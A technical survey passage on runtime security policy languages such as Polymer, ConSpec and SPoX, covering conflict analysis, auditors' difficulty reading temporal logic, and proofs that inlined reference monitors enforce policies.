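The example policy `memLimit` regulates `malloc` to limit how much memory a program may allocate. It has no effects, since halting the program does not count as one. The policy `fileAccess` regulates `fopen` and `fclose`. It suppresses attempts to close a file that the program has not opened, and closes any open files when the program ends, so its effect set is {`fclose`}. The two policies have no actions in common, so they can run in parallel.

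A third policy, `logPolicy`, records every action to detect suspicious behaviour. It cannot run in parallel with `fileAccess`, because it would miss the files that `fileAccess` closes. The type checker detects this because `fclose` is in the effect set of `fileAccess` and the regulated set of `logPolicy`. The author can instead run the policies in sequence, with `logPolicy` receiving the output of `fileAccess`. The type system allows any two policies to run in sequence, because the author has chosen which acts first.

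The policies may contain recursive functions, so no algorithm can predict everything they do. The type checker instead collects every effect the code might have, including those in branches that never run, so it may reject two policies that would never interfere with each other. Bauer and colleagues proved that the type system is sound, so if it accepts two parallel policies, one can never allow an action while the other suppresses it. Writing the proof exposed many errors in earlier versions of the system. At the time, they had not implemented the effect checks in Polymer. The checks do not show whether a policy terminates or is stricter than another.

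#### Solvers and bounded checking

More recent tools use SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with theories of numbers, strings and other data. *Static conflict detection for a policy language*, by Trieu, Dockins and Tolmach, describes an analysis in the compiler for Suppl, a policy language whose conditions are predicates but whose event handlers are imperative code. The analysis first collects every combination of actions in the handlers that might conflict, under the user's definition of a conflict. It then uses SMT solvers to rule out combinations whose actions can never occur together.

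Suppose a handler denies access before 9:00 and allows it after 17:00. The analysis first lists "deny" and "allow" as a possible conflict, then drops the warning because the solver shows that no time is both before 9:00 and after 17:00. If the author had typed 7:00 instead of 17:00, the solver would find a time, such as 8:00, when the handler does both. Trieu and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Coq that the solvers never remove a real conflict, but some remaining warnings may be false.

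Bounded checking limits the length of the trace instead. The tool follows the policy's code for a fixed number of events and loop iterations, translates all possible outcomes into a formula, and uses a solver to check whether any of them is an error. If it finds an error, it produces a trace that the author can replay. If it finds none, a longer trace may still contain one. For example, the earlier policy that a program's sends may never outnumber its file reads used a 32-bit counter, which wraps around to 0 after billions of reads. The monitor then blocks a send that the policy allows, but a search of up to 100 events would not find this bug.

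A symbolic check can find this bug in a single step by letting the counter start at any value. The solver finds that a read changes −1 to 0, so the monitor blocks a send that it would have allowed before the read. This is an error, because under this policy each read should permit one more send. The check does not establish whether the counter can reach −1, so the alarm could be false. This one is real, because the counter reaches −1 after 4,294,967,295 reads.

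These methods considerably weaken the argument that only declarative policies can be analysed. They also show that decidability is a poor measure of what a tool can do in practice. An exact comparison of two finite policies that store long strings may take so long that it is no more useful than the answer "unknown".

Restricted languages still have an advantage, because policy authors know in advance which questions a tool can answer. Adding a loop or a library call to a Polymer policy can make it too difficult to analyse, even if it was easy before. A small change to a ConSpec policy can slow matching but cannot make it undecidable, as long as the policy avoids conditions on objects.

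### Policies that never finish

A ConSpec monitor always reaches a decision, because its clauses contain finitely many guards and no loops. SPoX comes close to this guarantee, but when a policy tests a non-string object against a string pattern, the monitor calls the object's `toString` method. That method may belong to the untrusted program and may never return. If it doesn't return, the program hangs before the event takes place, so it harms only itself.

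Polymer policies can run forever in more ways. A method may contain an endless loop. A policy may also keep reacting to its own actions, because Polymer checks those too. Bauer and colleagues accept this risk so that a policy receives every call relevant to its decisions.

Suppose a policy responds to each file write by first inserting a line into a log file. Inserting the line is also a file write, so the monitor queries the policy about it, and the policy responds by inserting another line. The program's original write never takes place. Bauer and colleagues describe two wrappers that can prevent loops:

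- `QueryCalls`, which lets through the calls that a policy's `query` method makes, recognises them by inspecting the call stack. It does not help with the log, because the monitor writes the line only after `query` has returned.
- A `Filter` hides chosen actions from the policy. The author could use one to hide writes to the log file, which would end the loop. But if the filter hides all such writes, the policy will also miss any that the untrusted program makes, so the program could tamper with the log.

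The policy author has to notice the danger and choose the right wrapper. Effect sets could help by showing which policies might trigger themselves or each other. A tool could draw an arrow from action a to action b whenever a policy that regulates a may perform b. If the arrows form no cycle, policies cannot keep triggering new actions forever. In the example where one policy logs network connections to a file and another records file writes over the network, the arrows would form a cycle, and the tool could warn the author.

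This test would miss one kind of loop. After an `InsSug`, Polymer queries the policy about the original event again, and the policy may keep returning the same suggestion. `IncomingMail` could loop this way when the email client is about to exit, because it suggests closing the log whenever the log is still open. Normally the log closes at the first attempt and the client exits. If the log stayed open, the client would never exit, so a proof that the policy terminates would also have to show that Java's method for closing the log works.

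## Whether a reader can tell what a policy permits

No analysis of a policy can show that it is what its owner wanted. If Alice types `sent < 50` when she means `sent < 5`, matching still works, and her phone accepts a contract for 40 messages a day. Someone has to read the policy and compare it with what Alice meant. A notation that suits algorithms may not suit this reader, because a program can quickly search a thousand transitions, but a person reading them will probably miss a wrong one.

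Hamlen and Jones expect declarative policies to be easier for people to understand too. They argue that when a tool merges policy code into a program, someone who understands each separately may still not foresee how they behave together. For example, every line of the policy that logs file writes is easy to read, yet the policy keeps triggering itself. A SPoX policy adds no actions of its own, so its reader only has to work out which traces the automaton accepts.

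Hamlen and Jones concede that there is "still much room for error" in SPoX policies. In the core language, every possible variable name counts as declared and starts at 0, so a policy author who types `S` for `s` gets a second variable instead of an error message. The full language requires authors to declare their variables, which helps them find such typos. Hamlen and Jones also suggest generating policies from checkboxes or flowcharts.

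Their 17-line policy for the news reader RSSOwl, which they call short and easy to read, contains a gap that neither measure would reveal. The policy identifies files in the Windows directory with the regular expression `[A-Za-z]*:\\WINDOWS\\.*`, which requires a backslash on both sides of `WINDOWS`. But Java on Windows also accepts forward slashes, so a program can open `C:/WINDOWS/win.ini` without matching the pattern and then send the contents over the network. A reader will notice this only if they know how Windows file names work.

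### How much there is to read

Bauer and colleagues argue that a policy is much easier to understand when all of it is in one place. If programmers scatter security checks through many modules, a reader may have trouble finding them all. Java's stack inspection has this problem because the checks are spread across the system libraries. SAL, PSLang, Polymer, ConSpec and SPoX solve it by having authors write the policy separately from the program. Someone who wants to know what Polymer's email policy permits can read its 1,800 lines without reading the email client's 50,000.

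Erlingsson and Schneider's SAL version of Java's security manager is far shorter than the Polymer policy. It covers three Java packages in about four pages, or perhaps 200 lines. But the two policies do such different jobs that their lengths are of little use for comparing the notations. The SAL policy relies on existing Java functions to make its decisions, and an auditor would have to read those too. The Polymer policy includes its own decision logic and also backs up outgoing mail, asks the user to confirm recipients and warns about attachments.

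For a small policy, length doesn't distinguish imperative from declarative languages. Not counting blank lines, the rule against sending after a file read took 7 lines in the PSLang sketch, 9 in ConSpec, 10 in SAL and 15 in Polymer. Length also differs among imperative languages. The email policies are more than a third shorter in PoCo than in Polymer.

The Polymer policy's `AutoUpdate` component matters more to an auditor than the policy's length. It checks a remote site once a day for a new version of the policy and loads it into the running program. Engineers can therefore respond quickly to new attacks, but a policy someone approved on Monday may no longer be in force on Tuesday. A ConSpec policy cannot replace itself, because its updates can only assign values to variables.

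### An audit of ConSpec's example policy

The ConSpec policy that makes a program ask before it connects comes from Aktug and Naliuka, who also state it in English: an application must not overwrite local files, and once it has accessed an existing file, it needs the user's approval before it opens a connection. The ConSpec version has two boolean variables, `accessed` and `permission`, which both start as false, and three clauses:

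| Event | Guards, in order | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program opens a file | The program is creating a new file | None |
| | The program is opening an existing file to read it | `accessed = true` |
| Before the program opens a connection | `accessed` is false | `permission = false` |
| | `accessed` and `permission` are both true | `permission = false` |
| After the dialogue box returns an answer | The answer is "Yes" | `permission = true` |

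Suppose a program reads an existing file, asks the user whether it may connect, and gets the answer "No". It accepts this and carries on offline. Under the English rule it has done nothing wrong, since it never opened a connection. The ConSpec text gives a different result:

1. When the program opens the file, the second guard of the first clause is true, so `accessed` becomes true.
2. The dialogue box returns "No". This is a normal return from a method that the policy names in an `AFTER` clause, so it is an event that the monitor must check.
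3. The clause has one guard, which requires the answer "Yes", so it is false.
4. The clause has no `ELSE`. By ConSpec's definition, the automaton then has no transition for this event.
5. The monitor that Aktug and Naliuka describe terminates a program when no guard is true. The user has declined a connection, and the application closes.

The same thing happens if the program has not read any file and asks without needing to. If the dialogue box fails with an error, however, the program continues, because the policy has no `EXCEPTIONAL` clause for it. This is a reading of the published text, and the policy may have been written for a dialogue box that returns only "Yes", though such a box would be of little use for requesting approval because the user could not refuse.

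The obvious repair is to add `ELSE -> { skip; }`, so that a "No" changes nothing. This introduces a worse error. Suppose the user answers "Yes", the program does not connect, and it later asks again and gets a "No". `permission` is still true from the first answer, so the program may now connect against the user's latest decision. The clause should instead withdraw the permission:

```
AFTER string answer = GUI.AskConnect() PERFORM
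    answer.equals("Yes") -> { permission = true; }
    ELSE -> { permission = false; }
```

| What happens | As published | With `skip` | With `permission = false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, "No", continue offline | Halts at "No" | Continues | Continues |
| Read, "Yes", "No", connect | Halts at "No" | Connects | Halts at the connection |
| "Yes", read, connect | Connects | Connects | Connects |

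The last row shows another gap, which the corrected clause does not fix. The user approves a connection before the program has read anything, and the approval still counts after the program reads a file. The English sentence seems to require approval after the file access. Setting `permission` to false at every read would enforce this, but a second read before connecting would then cancel an approval given after the first. The English sentence does not specify whether a second read should do so, so the policy's owner has to decide.

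A programmer could easily overlook the missing `ELSE`, because the guard looks like an `if` statement. In PSLang, the corresponding line would be `if (answer.equals("Yes")) permission = true;`, and a "No" would do nothing, so the imperative version would have the error in the `skip` column. That error is harder to find by testing. The published ConSpec policy closes the application the first time anyone answers "No", but the PSLang code goes wrong only if the "No" follows a "Yes" that the program has not used. SPoX readers could make a similar mistake, because the core and full languages treat an event without a matching edge in opposite ways.

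ConSpec's restrictions made the audit short because there are only four combinations of the two variables, and the language definition specifies what happens when every guard is false. But the reader still has to think to check the case where the user says "No". Automatic conflict detection would not help here, because a clause with a single guard has no other guard to conflict with.

### How well people read temporal logic

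No published study seems to have compared how well people understand the same policies written in SAL, PSLang, Polymer, ConSpec or SPoX. The closest evidence concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), a declarative notation that JavaMOP accepts for policies. An LTL formula describes a trace with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). The rule against sending after a file read becomes G(FileRead → G ¬Send), which means that whenever the program reads a file, it never sends from that point on.

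Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied what people get wrong in linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. They collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students, then tested for them in two more groups of students and in researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English, as a reader of a policy would, and English into formulas, as an author would.

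*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added students new to LTL, as well as students and researchers who worked with a version of LTL for finite traces.

| Participants | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
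| 22 students, finite traces, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, finite traces, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, finite traces | 20% | 34% |
| 31 novices, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The first three rows come from the 2022 study. The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. Every group did better at reading than at writing, which is encouraging for auditors, but even trained readers misread about one formula in six. The questions were short and mostly about coloured lights, whereas a real policy would contain many formulas.

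Several of the mistakes would change what a security policy permits:

- *A missing "always".* Without the outer G, the formula FileRead → G ¬Send restricts only programs whose very first event is a file read. Any other program may read and send freely. Leaving out a G was the most common writing error in the 2022 study, and some readers assumed a G that was not there.
- *"Until" as a promise.* The formula ¬Send U Approved forbids sending before approval, but it also requires approval to come eventually. A program that never asks and never sends violates it. About half of the 57 students missed this requirement, which also takes the formula out of reach of a monitor that can only halt the program.
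- *"Until" as a switch.* Some readers think that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, set the two readings side by side and give "no cookie until the homework is done" as an example formula. On the mistaken reading, the child has to eat a cookie the moment the homework is finished.
- *The end of the trace.* On an infinite trace, G(X(red)) means that a red light is on from the second state onwards. On a finite trace nothing satisfies it, because the last state has no next state. A monitor that applied such a rule to programs that end would reject them all.

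Another formula in the 2022 study required that whenever a red light is on, it goes off in the next state and comes on again in the one after. Several participants wrote that the light blinks forever, but the formula also holds if the light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that participants might have avoided the error if they had also been required to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

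The later study gives some support to this idea. The students trained in finite-trace logic misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula only 2 to 3% of the time, compared with 16% when they described a formula in words. The researchers' error rates were 8% and 20%. Seeing sample traces along with the policy may therefore help auditors. The trace "read a file, ask, receive a No, halt" would have exposed the problem in ConSpec's example at once, and a tool can easily produce such traces from a small automaton.

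### Judging whether a specification is safe

An auditor usually has to do more than translate a formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a task closer to an audit. Its 62 adult participants, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups, saw a series of scenes from a game of capture the flag. Each scene came with a specification of the blue team's movements, written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical values. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

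Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. In an audit, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error because it means approving a policy that permits harm. The bias may matter even more when people check rules drafted by a language model.

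Participants who knew formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with them. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so an auditor's confidence is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The task was harder than checking a simple prohibition, because a valid specification had to both keep the blue team safe and make it fetch the flag.

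Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret. None had tested this on anyone other than its authors. They describe an earlier experiment by Bollin and colleagues with students learning the specification language Z, who were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols but only 63% of the time about incomplete operations. A ConSpec clause without an `ELSE` is probably similar, since the reader again has to work out the effect of something missing from the text.

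Participants' performance in the capture-the-flag experiment did not differ significantly between the raw formula, an indented version in English words and a decision tree. However, *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports clear differences between notations in two experiments with 216 participants. *Property specification patterns*, a catalogue of named common rules, were the easiest to understand. The running example would be written as "Send is absent after FileRead" in this style. LTL was the hardest to understand. A likely reason for the different results is that the English version in the capture-the-flag experiment kept the structure of the formula, while a pattern replaces several nested operators with one familiar idea.

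Event Processing Language, the notation in the middle, is especially relevant to policies. It consists of queries over a stream of events that can specify how each observed pattern changes the truth value of a property, much as a PSLang or ConSpec policy updates its state at each event. Participants understood it better than LTL, which leaves the updates implicit, so a more abstract notation can be harder to read than one that spells out what happens at each event. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 people wrote rules instead. Patterns again gave the most correct results overall, but more advanced users seemed to do just as well with the event queries.

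### Comparisons with code

All of these experiments compare formal notations with each other or with English. In *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, Snook (2001) compared a formal specification with code by asking computer science students what a system does, using either a Z specification or a Java program that implements it. The results supported Snook's hypothesis that formal specifications are no harder to understand than code. Experienced users of formal methods had said much the same in interviews with Snook. They had also said that the real difficulty is writing specifications, which agrees with the error rates for LTL.

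"No more difficult" is a weaker claim than "easier", which is the claim made for declarative policies. The experiment also used a Z specification, which differs from a policy, and an ordinary Java implementation, whereas a PSLang policy can be as short as seven lines. A direct test would give one group of programmers a set of ConSpec policies and another group the same policies in Polymer, with the same errors planted in both, and count how many each group found. Until someone runs that test, the main support for the claim that declarative policies are easier to audit is that they cannot take actions of their own and give the reader fewer possible states to consider.

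## Proving that the monitor enforces the policy

Even if Alice has read her policy and it is exactly the rule she wants, she still relies on a rewriter to turn it into checks inside the program, and the rewriter may have bugs. It might overlook one way of sending a message, or insert a check that the program can jump past. A proof can rule out such bugs, but it first needs a definition of what it means to enforce a policy.

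In *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification*, Sridhar and Hamlen set two requirements for a rewriter that turns a program e into a program e′. They treat the policy P as the set of programs that behave acceptably.

- *Soundness:* e′ ∈ P. Every trace of the rewritten program is allowed.
- *Transparency:* if e ∈ P, then e′ ≈ e, where ≈ means that two programs behave the same way.

Neither is enough alone, since halting every program at once is usually sound and changing nothing is transparent.

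This version of transparency protects only programs that never break the rule. An email client that occasionally sends a message after reading a file is not in P, so the rewriter could disable it completely and still count as transparent. Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010), in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs*, use a stricter version. With T(e) for the set of traces that e can produce and Γ for the allowed traces, they require

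T(e) ∩ Γ ⊆ T(e′),

so the client must keep all of its allowed traces, whatever it does in other runs.

### Why the policy needs a meaning of its own

If the first block of the PSLang policy against sending after a file read mistakenly sets `hasRead = false` instead of `hasRead = true`, the rewriter copies that line into the program, which can then send messages after reading files. If the policy is defined as whatever the inserted code does, this program still satisfies it, and so would a program with any other code inserted there.

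A proof about such a policy could still show that the code runs at every listed call and that the program cannot alter `hasRead`. But it could not show that no send follows a read, because the only statement of the rule is the code with the typing error. Proving that requires a set of allowed traces defined independently of the inserted code, such as the set that a ConSpec automaton accepts.

### Running the program beside the automaton

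The proof idea for ConSpec starts from a hypothetical joint run of the original program and the automaton. A state of this joint run is a pair (C, q), where C is the program's state, including its memory, and q is the automaton's state. At each step either the program or the automaton moves. The automaton must make its transition immediately before each call that the policy names in a `BEFORE` clause, and immediately after each return that the policy names in an `AFTER` or `EXCEPTIONAL` clause. If the automaton has no transition for a call, the joint run cannot continue.

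The joint run obeys the policy by construction, so it remains to show that the inlined program behaves in the same way. For a program that reads a file and then tries to send, the two compare as follows:

| Next event | Inlined program | Joint run |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The field `hasRead` is false | The automaton is in the state hasRead = false |
| Read | The inserted code sets the field to true, then the read goes ahead | The automaton moves to hasRead = true, then the read goes ahead |
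| Send | The inserted code finds no true guard and exits | The automaton has no transition |

Aktug and Naliuka propose to prove the match with a *bisimulation*, a relation between the states of two systems such that, from any two related states, each system can match any step of the other and the resulting states are also related. Here, a state of the inlined program is related to (C, q) if its program part is C and its monitor fields hold the values in q.

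The argument has three cases. At the start, the fields have the initial values that the policy declares. At an ordinary instruction, both systems do the same thing, and the fields do not change because they belong to a new class that the original program cannot name. At a monitored call, the inserted code tries the same guards in the same order as the automaton. It takes several instructions where the automaton takes one step, so the argument must treat the inserted block as a single step. Because the matching works in both directions, a complete proof of this kind would establish transparency as well as soundness.

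### A proof that a phone can check

Aktug and Naliuka only outline this argument. In *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring*, Aktug, Dam and Gurov (2008) prove soundness in a related way. They show that a program obeys a ConSpec policy if and only if each of its executions fits into a joint run. They represent the automaton's half of that run with *ghost variables*, which appear only in annotations to the program and do not exist when it runs.

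The annotations come in three layers. The first updates the ghost variables as the automaton would and asserts, at each monitored call, that the automaton has a transition. Aktug and colleagues prove that these assertions always hold if and only if the program obeys the policy, but no algorithm can check this for every program. The second asserts that the ghost variables equal the monitor's real fields whenever the program calls a method or returns from one. The third adds an assertion to every instruction, so that a checker can examine the instructions one at a time.

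Inside an inserted block, the checker works backwards. It starts from what must be true after the block and computes the *weakest precondition*, the least that must be true before it. Write g for the ghost copy of `hasRead`:

- *Before a send,* the automaton has a transition only if g is false. The inserted code reaches the send only if `hasRead` is false. The precondition is therefore "if `hasRead` is false, then g is false", which follows from g = `hasRead`.
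- *Before a read,* the annotation sets g to true, so `hasRead` must be true as well. The inserted code has just set it to true, so nothing more is needed.

One backward pass is enough because ConSpec does not allow loops in its updates, so the inserted code has none. If ConSpec allowed them, someone would have to give the checker an invariant for each loop, which is a condition that holds on every iteration.

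Aktug and colleagues prove that every program rewritten by their inliner obeys its policy. The proof covers only soundness. They argue informally that the inserted code changes nothing except by ending the program at a violation, since it writes only to its own variables. One step of the soundness proof also assumes that the inliner translates ConSpec expressions into matching bytecode, which they illustrate with an example but do not prove in full. They leave out reflection, multithreading and policies that cover more than one run. They also treat library methods as single instructions, so the monitor does not detect messages that a library method sends internally.

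A developer can ship the annotations with the application, and the phone's user then needs to trust only the checker. In this approach, called *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program has to find the proof and the user only has to check it. Dam and Lundblad (2010), in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, built such a system for single-threaded programs. Checking a proof in their system takes time polynomial in the size of the program.

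Sridhar and Hamlen nevertheless count ConSpec among the languages whose policies are too close to code. They say that checking a rewritten program against a ConSpec contract amounts to applying the contract to the original program again and comparing the results, so the checker has to duplicate much of the rewriter. This does not fit the method described above, in which the checker does not need the original program and accepts the output of any inliner that keeps its fields synchronized with the ghost variables at the required points. They also object that the contract's author must ensure the guards are adequate, which is true, but a SPoX author has the same responsibility for the edges.

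A proof that the monitor enforces a policy does little to reveal a mistake in the policy itself. The old policy closed an application when its user answered "No". In the 2008 version, a "No" sets `permission` to false and the program continues, which is the repair suggested earlier. The method would have certified programs under the old policy just as readily, by proving that they close at the first "No".

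### Programs with several threads

All of this assumes that the program does one thing at a time. Most real programs have several threads that run concurrently and share memory. Suppose a policy allows one message, and two threads try to send at the same moment. Both may find `sent < 1` true before either has updated `sent`, and both messages go out. The monitor therefore has to keep its state locked from the check until the update is complete.

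Locks can change what a program does even when it obeys the policy. Dam and colleagues give an example like this one, in which both variables start at 0 and `event()` is a monitored call:

```
Thread 1             Thread 2
before = 1;          x = after;
event();             event();
after = 1;           y = before;
                     if (x == 1 && y == 0) event();
```

The third event is possible because Java lets compilers and processors reorder accesses to shared variables when the threads do not synchronise. Thread 2 may see the new value of `after` and the old value of `before`, so `before` is not necessarily 1 when `x` is 1. A lock around each event prevents this reordering, and the monitored program never produces the third event. If the policy allows three events, the monitor has removed an allowed trace.

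Probably no user would miss that trace, and Dam and colleagues consider transparency meaningful only for programs that synchronise properly. For other programs they use *strong conservativity* instead, which requires every complete trace of the monitored program to be a complete trace of the original, cut off just before the first violation if there is one.

A monitor that holds its lock for the whole of a call can make the program hang. Suppose two threads each call a method that waits until the other thread has called it too. The first thread takes the monitor's lock and waits. The second cannot get the lock, so it never makes its call, and both threads wait forever. Dam and colleagues' monitor holds the lock this way, so their proof of strong conservativity assumes that no monitored method waits for another thread. The proof also assumes that the Java virtual machine never raises an internal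 error, because the monitor ends the program if one occurs inside the inserted code.

The rewriter for PSLang avoids the hanging by releasing the lock just before the call. For the rule against sending after a file read, this leaves a gap:

1. Thread A asks to send. `hasRead` is false, so the monitor agrees and releases the lock.
2. Thread B asks to read. The monitor sets `hasRead` to true, and the read goes ahead.
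3. Thread A sends its message, after the read.

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) showed that no inliner for multithreaded Java can be both sound and transparent for every policy. In *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) then identified exactly the policies for which an inliner can be both, which they call *race-free*. Roughly, a policy is race-free if its verdict does not depend on the order of concurrent events. A limit of five messages is race-free because it does not matter which thread sends first. By this description, the rule against sending after a file read is not race-free when a read and a send can overlap.

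Part of the difficulty is that the rule itself is ambiguous. Sridhar and Hamlen point out that "after" has no single meaning when reads and sends take time and can overlap, so the policy has to specify which overlaps it permits. An automaton that reads one event at a time hides this choice from the policy's author.

The monitors can still be useful. The 2010 inliner enforced policies on four mobile applications. One policy stopped a Snake game from using the network after it had read the phone's memory. On a Sony Ericsson phone, a million calls to an empty method took 1,358 milliseconds with the monitor and 407 without, so each check added about a microsecond. The test did not measure how long threads wait for the lock.

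### Whether PSLang and Polymer are beyond proof

Aktug and Naliuka wrote in 2007 that users must trust PSLang's inlining algorithm because "no proof of its correctness can be constructed". They blamed the lack of a formal semantics. They made the same criticism of Polymer, but they had overlooked its 2005 semantics.

This semantics covers a small functional language in which an application can run a monitored function only through a construct called `invk`, which always consults the policy first. Bauer and colleagues prove type safety with two theorems. A well-typed program stays well typed as it runs, and it never gets stuck, meaning that at each point it has finished, halted or raised an exception, or it can take another step.

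Working through the rules also exposed a flaw policy authors need to know about. Polymer lets every action through while a policy is initialising, because the real policy does not exist yet. The application has not started at that point, so only the policy's own actions go unmonitored.

The theorems don't show that Polymer's rewriter inserts the equivalent of `invk` around every sensitive method, which it has to do because Java programs contain no `invk`. They also don't connect a policy to a separate statement of which traces are allowed.

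Neither gap makes a proof impossible. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. C is Turing-complete, but the proof only has to show that translation preserves a program's behaviour, not determine what that behaviour is. Someone could prove in the same way that a rewriter for PSLang or Polymer preserves the behaviour of policy code. Later papers from the ConSpec group make weaker claims. Aktug and colleagues write that PSLang makes the correctness of monitors undecidable, and Dam and colleagues only that it makes proofs difficult. Undecidability is a serious obstacle for a phone that has to check every new application automatically, but it does not stop a person from proving a theorem about one rewriter.

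One can also prove that an individual Polymer policy enforces a separately stated rule. For the policy `NoSendAfterRead`, the rule is G(FileRead → G ¬Send) and the invariant is that `hasRead` is true once the monitor has allowed a read. The `accept` method sets `hasRead` to true just before the read, and from then on `query` returns a `HaltSug` for every send. The proof takes a few lines, but it fails if another policy can overrule the `HaltSug`. It also applies only to this policy, whereas the theorem about ConSpec's inliner covers every ConSpec policy for a single run.

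### Checking each rewritten program

Another approach is to leave the rewriter unproved and check each program it produces. Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar (2012) do this for SPoX in *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification*, with a tool called Cheko. Cheko takes a policy and a rewritten program, explores every path through the code, and either proves that no path can violate the policy or rejects the program.

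One of their policies allows ten emails in each run. The inserted code stores the count in two fields, `s` and `temp`, and does the following before each email:

```
if (s >= 0 && s <= 9) temp = s + 1;
if (s == 10) exit();
s = temp;
Mail.send();
```

Cheko tracks these fields together with A, the true state of the automaton. It starts with A = `s` = `temp`. A send is a violation only if A is 10. In that case `s` is also 10, so the second line ends the program before the send. If A is between 0 and 9, the inserted code raises both fields by one, and the send then raises A by one. All three values are equal again, so Cheko accepts the code. Without the second line, it could not rule out a send with A = 10 and would reject the program.

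The rewriter supplies hints about which fields store the security state and where they may briefly differ from A. Cheko does not assume these hints are correct, so a wrong hint can slow it down or make it reject a safe program, but cannot make it accept an unsafe one.

The case studies cover 25 combinations of program and policy, including these:

| Program | Policy | Relevant events | Verification time |
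|---|---|---|---|
| JVMail | At most ten emails | 2 | 35 seconds |
| jWeather | No sending after reading Windows files | 46 | 5 minutes |
| XNap | No downloading without sharing | 4 | 25 minutes |
| Webgoat | No malicious input | 2 | 3 hours |

Reasoning about the policy took only two minutes of the three hours for Webgoat. Hamlen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining time to how their prototype passes data between its parts.

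Cheko correctly rejected six of the rewritten programs, including jWeather. These programs contained exception handlers so broad that they could catch errors raised inside the inserted code. Control could then leave a check halfway through, with the stored state no longer matching the automaton. Hamlen and colleagues had not known about this flaw in their rewriter. They manually moved the inserted code outside the handlers' scope, and Cheko then accepted all six programs. This is good evidence that an informal argument for a rewriter's correctness is not enough, even when experts make it.

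Cheko can also check code that did not come from the rewriter, so a remedy does not have to be trusted. Hamlen and colleagues manually added code to JVMail that encrypts and logs each message, and Cheko proved that every message is encrypted, then logged, then sent.

The tool handles only single-threaded programs. It also rejects monitors that keep the states of individual objects in a hash table, because it cannot analyse collisions between entries. It does not check transparency. Sridhar and Hamlen found that almost all such tools omit this check, partly because nobody has a good general definition of "behaves the same way" for programs that interact with users and networks. They credit Chudnov and Naumann with the first formal proof of transparency for a real inlined monitor, in 2010. That monitor controls information flow, so its designers could define behaviour as a relation between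 inputs and outputs.

A program that passes verification is also only as safe as its policy. As printed, the rule for jWeather has the same gap as the RSSOwl policy, so a verified program could still use forward slashes to read a Windows file and then send the file's contents.

### How much code has to be correct

Every proof leaves some code that users have to trust. The designers of SASI and Cheko published line counts for theirs:

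| System | Trusted code | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SASI for Java | Parser, partial evaluator and compiler for SAL | 4,200 lines, plus 3,950 for an assembler and disassembler |
| SASI for Intel | The same parts, plus a rewriter | 5,150 lines, plus assumptions about the C compiler |
| Polymer | Rewriter, policy compiler, Java compiler and the policy itself | 1,800 lines for the email policy alone |
| Cheko | The checker | 14,300 lines, plus a Prolog system |

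All of them also rely on the processor or the Java virtual machine. Erlingsson and Schneider don't count SASI's assembler and disassembler as additions to the trusted components, because every Java virtual machine already has to trust similar ones.

As with Naccio, a policy language based on Java adds a Java compiler to the trusted computing base. The compiler that produced the untrusted program does not need to be trusted, because the virtual machine checks the type safety of the bytecode. But if a compiler mistranslates the policy, the monitor enforces the wrong rule without anything detecting the error. Polymer, for example, compiles policies to Java and passes the result to an ordinary Java compiler. The risk is probably smaller than the size of a Java compiler suggests, because millions of programmers test it every day, whereas few people ever used the compiler for SAL.

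Cheko is more than three times as large as the SAL tools for Java, so checking the output does not necessarily leave less code to trust. The comparison is a little unfair, because SASI translates a short list of states, while Cheko must analyze whatever code a rewriter inserts. Hamlen and colleagues proved that Cheko's algorithm never accepts an unsafe program, but the proof covers a core subset of Java bytecode, not the 14,300 lines that implement the algorithm. A checker is more worthwhile than a proof about one rewriter if rewriters change often. Sridhar and Hamlen cite web advertisements, where new attacks keep forcing changes to the inserted code, which would make each proof obsolete.

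### What a proof costs now

With a declarative language, one proof about the monitor can cover many policies. In 2019 Joshua Schneider, David Basin and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a monitor for a temporal logic with time limits and data. Their theorem covers every formula that the monitor accepts, so someone who writes a new policy needs no new proof about the monitor. They also compared its output with that of two unverified monitors and found discrepancies. Machine-checked proofs for the authorisation language Cedar similarly cover all of its policies. Fixed policies are also well suited to proof. Sridhar and Hamlen describe two sandboxes for machine code, PittSFIeld and Google's Native Client, whose safety rests on a machine-checked proof that their guard instructions adequately enforce a single narrow rule about memory and jumps.

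Policy code needs a new proof for each policy and each later change. Writing these proofs used to take far too much work for most purposes. The proof of the operating system kernel seL4, completed in 2009, took about 11 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. At that rate, it would be impractical to verify a policy that `AutoUpdate` may replace the next day.

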